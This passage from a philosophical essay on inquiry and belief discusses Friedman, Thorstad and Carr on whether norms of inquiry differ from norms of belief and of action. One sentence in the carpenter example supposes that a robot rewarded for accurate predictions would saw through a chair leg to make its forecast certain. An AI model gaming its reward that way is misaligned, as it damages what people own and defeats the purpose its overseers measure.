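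A defender of separation can still claim that, once the method and the description of the evidence are fixed, the stakes should not further affect the probability. Douglas's argument does not refute this claim, but it is narrower than what Jeffrey wanted, because two carpenters who worry about different mistakes may reasonably choose different methods and so report different probabilities about the same chair. They can reduce the problem by stating their methods, as long as the reader knows enough to correct for them.

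### Following the evidence and pursuing a question

Choosing a method is part of inquiry, and philosophers disagree about whether the norms of inquiry belong with the norms of belief or with those of action. In *The Epistemic and the Zetetic* (2020), Jane Friedman argued that the norms of inquiry conflict with the norms of belief. ("Zetetic" comes from the Greek word for seeking.) Suppose you want to know how many windows the Chrysler Building has, and you stand in the street counting them. You also have excellent evidence about other things, such as what passers-by are wearing. Under a standard norm of belief, you may form any belief that your evidence strongly supports. But if you stop to think about the passers-by, you will lose count. Under a norm of inquiry, you ought to do what answering your question requires, so you ought not to form those beliefs now.

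Friedman took this to suggest that epistemologists may have to revise the traditional norms. David Thorstad disagreed in *Inquiry and the Epistemic* (2021), arguing that the traditional norms are about which beliefs your evidence supports, while norms of inquiry are about what to do with your time and attention. There can be tension between them, just as a good person may sometimes do the wrong thing, but Thorstad considers this an ordinary feature of evaluation and not a sign that the traditional norms are mistaken.

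That seems the better diagnosis of the windows case. Ignoring a passer-by's hat isn't the same as believing that the passer-by has no hat. Your goal affects which questions you take up, as Harman had already allowed, but not which answers are right. If your goal is to count windows, forming a belief about the hat is a mistake, but the belief itself may be well supported.

Jennifer Carr reports in *Accuracy, Inquiry, and Belief* that Thorstad also holds that the norms for inquiry are the same as those for doing anything else. On this view, pressing on the seat is worthwhile if the information is worth the effort. Carr gives two reasons for thinking that inquiry has standards of its own. First, an experiment that starves or shocks octopuses may be good inquiry and still be morally wrong, as some scientists say of experiments that European law prohibits. Second, almost everything people do gives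 them evidence, so it is hard to find a special class of acts for the norms to cover. Even eating a taco gives evidence that the salsa hasn't gone bad. Carr argues that if inquiry is to be a subject at all, it must have its own kind of evaluation.

### Discovering a truth and making one

Carr argues that an inquiry can lead to the most accurate beliefs without being the best inquiry by this kind of evaluation. Suppose a biologist finds a small isolated ecosystem and wants to know how it will develop. Watching it would leave much about its future uncertain, while burning it to ash would make its future easy to predict. Similarly, someone who wonders where a flock of birds will be next January could trap the birds and keep them in the basement. Both acts would make the inquirer's beliefs more accurate, but the norms of inquiry don't require either.

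The carpenter can also reduce expected error by changing the chair. If the chair has a 0.05 chance of breaking, the carpenter's expected squared error is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. Sawing through a leg makes it certain that the chair will break when somebody sits on it, so the carpenter can predict the break with an expected error of zero. A robot rewarded for accurate predictions would have the same reason to saw through the leg.

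One could object that a biologist who burns the ecosystem loses the chance to learn how it would have developed. Carr replies that we can change the example so that the biologist could never have learned most of this anyway. The biologist might also have learned something about biology in general, but we can suppose that there are many similar ecosystems from which others will learn the same things.

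Carr's diagnosis is that inquiry aims to discover truths, not create them. The detective's record and the shopper's list differ in the same way, and a measure of accuracy doesn't capture that difference. So even people who think inquiry falls under practical norms would be mistaken to treat it as choice with accuracy in place of utility.

Carr leaves open why creating the truth should be bad for inquiry and not merely useless. One possibility is that someone who decides to change the answer has stopped inquiring, but this would make burning the ecosystem no worse for inquiry than taking a break to play video games. Another is that inquirers should care only about accuracy on matters they can't now influence, including what would happen if they took each available action. The biologist can't affect how the ecosystem would develop if left alone, but burning it can remove the chance to find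 out.

The second proposal explains why an experiment may change the thing it tests. Dropping a sandbag on a chair may destroy the chair as thoroughly as sawing it up would, but it also shows whether the chair could hold that weight. The carpenter may choose the sandbag, the chair and the time of the test for practical reasons, such as who is coming to dinner. If the chair holds, those reasons should not affect how much the carpenter lowers the estimated probability that it will break.
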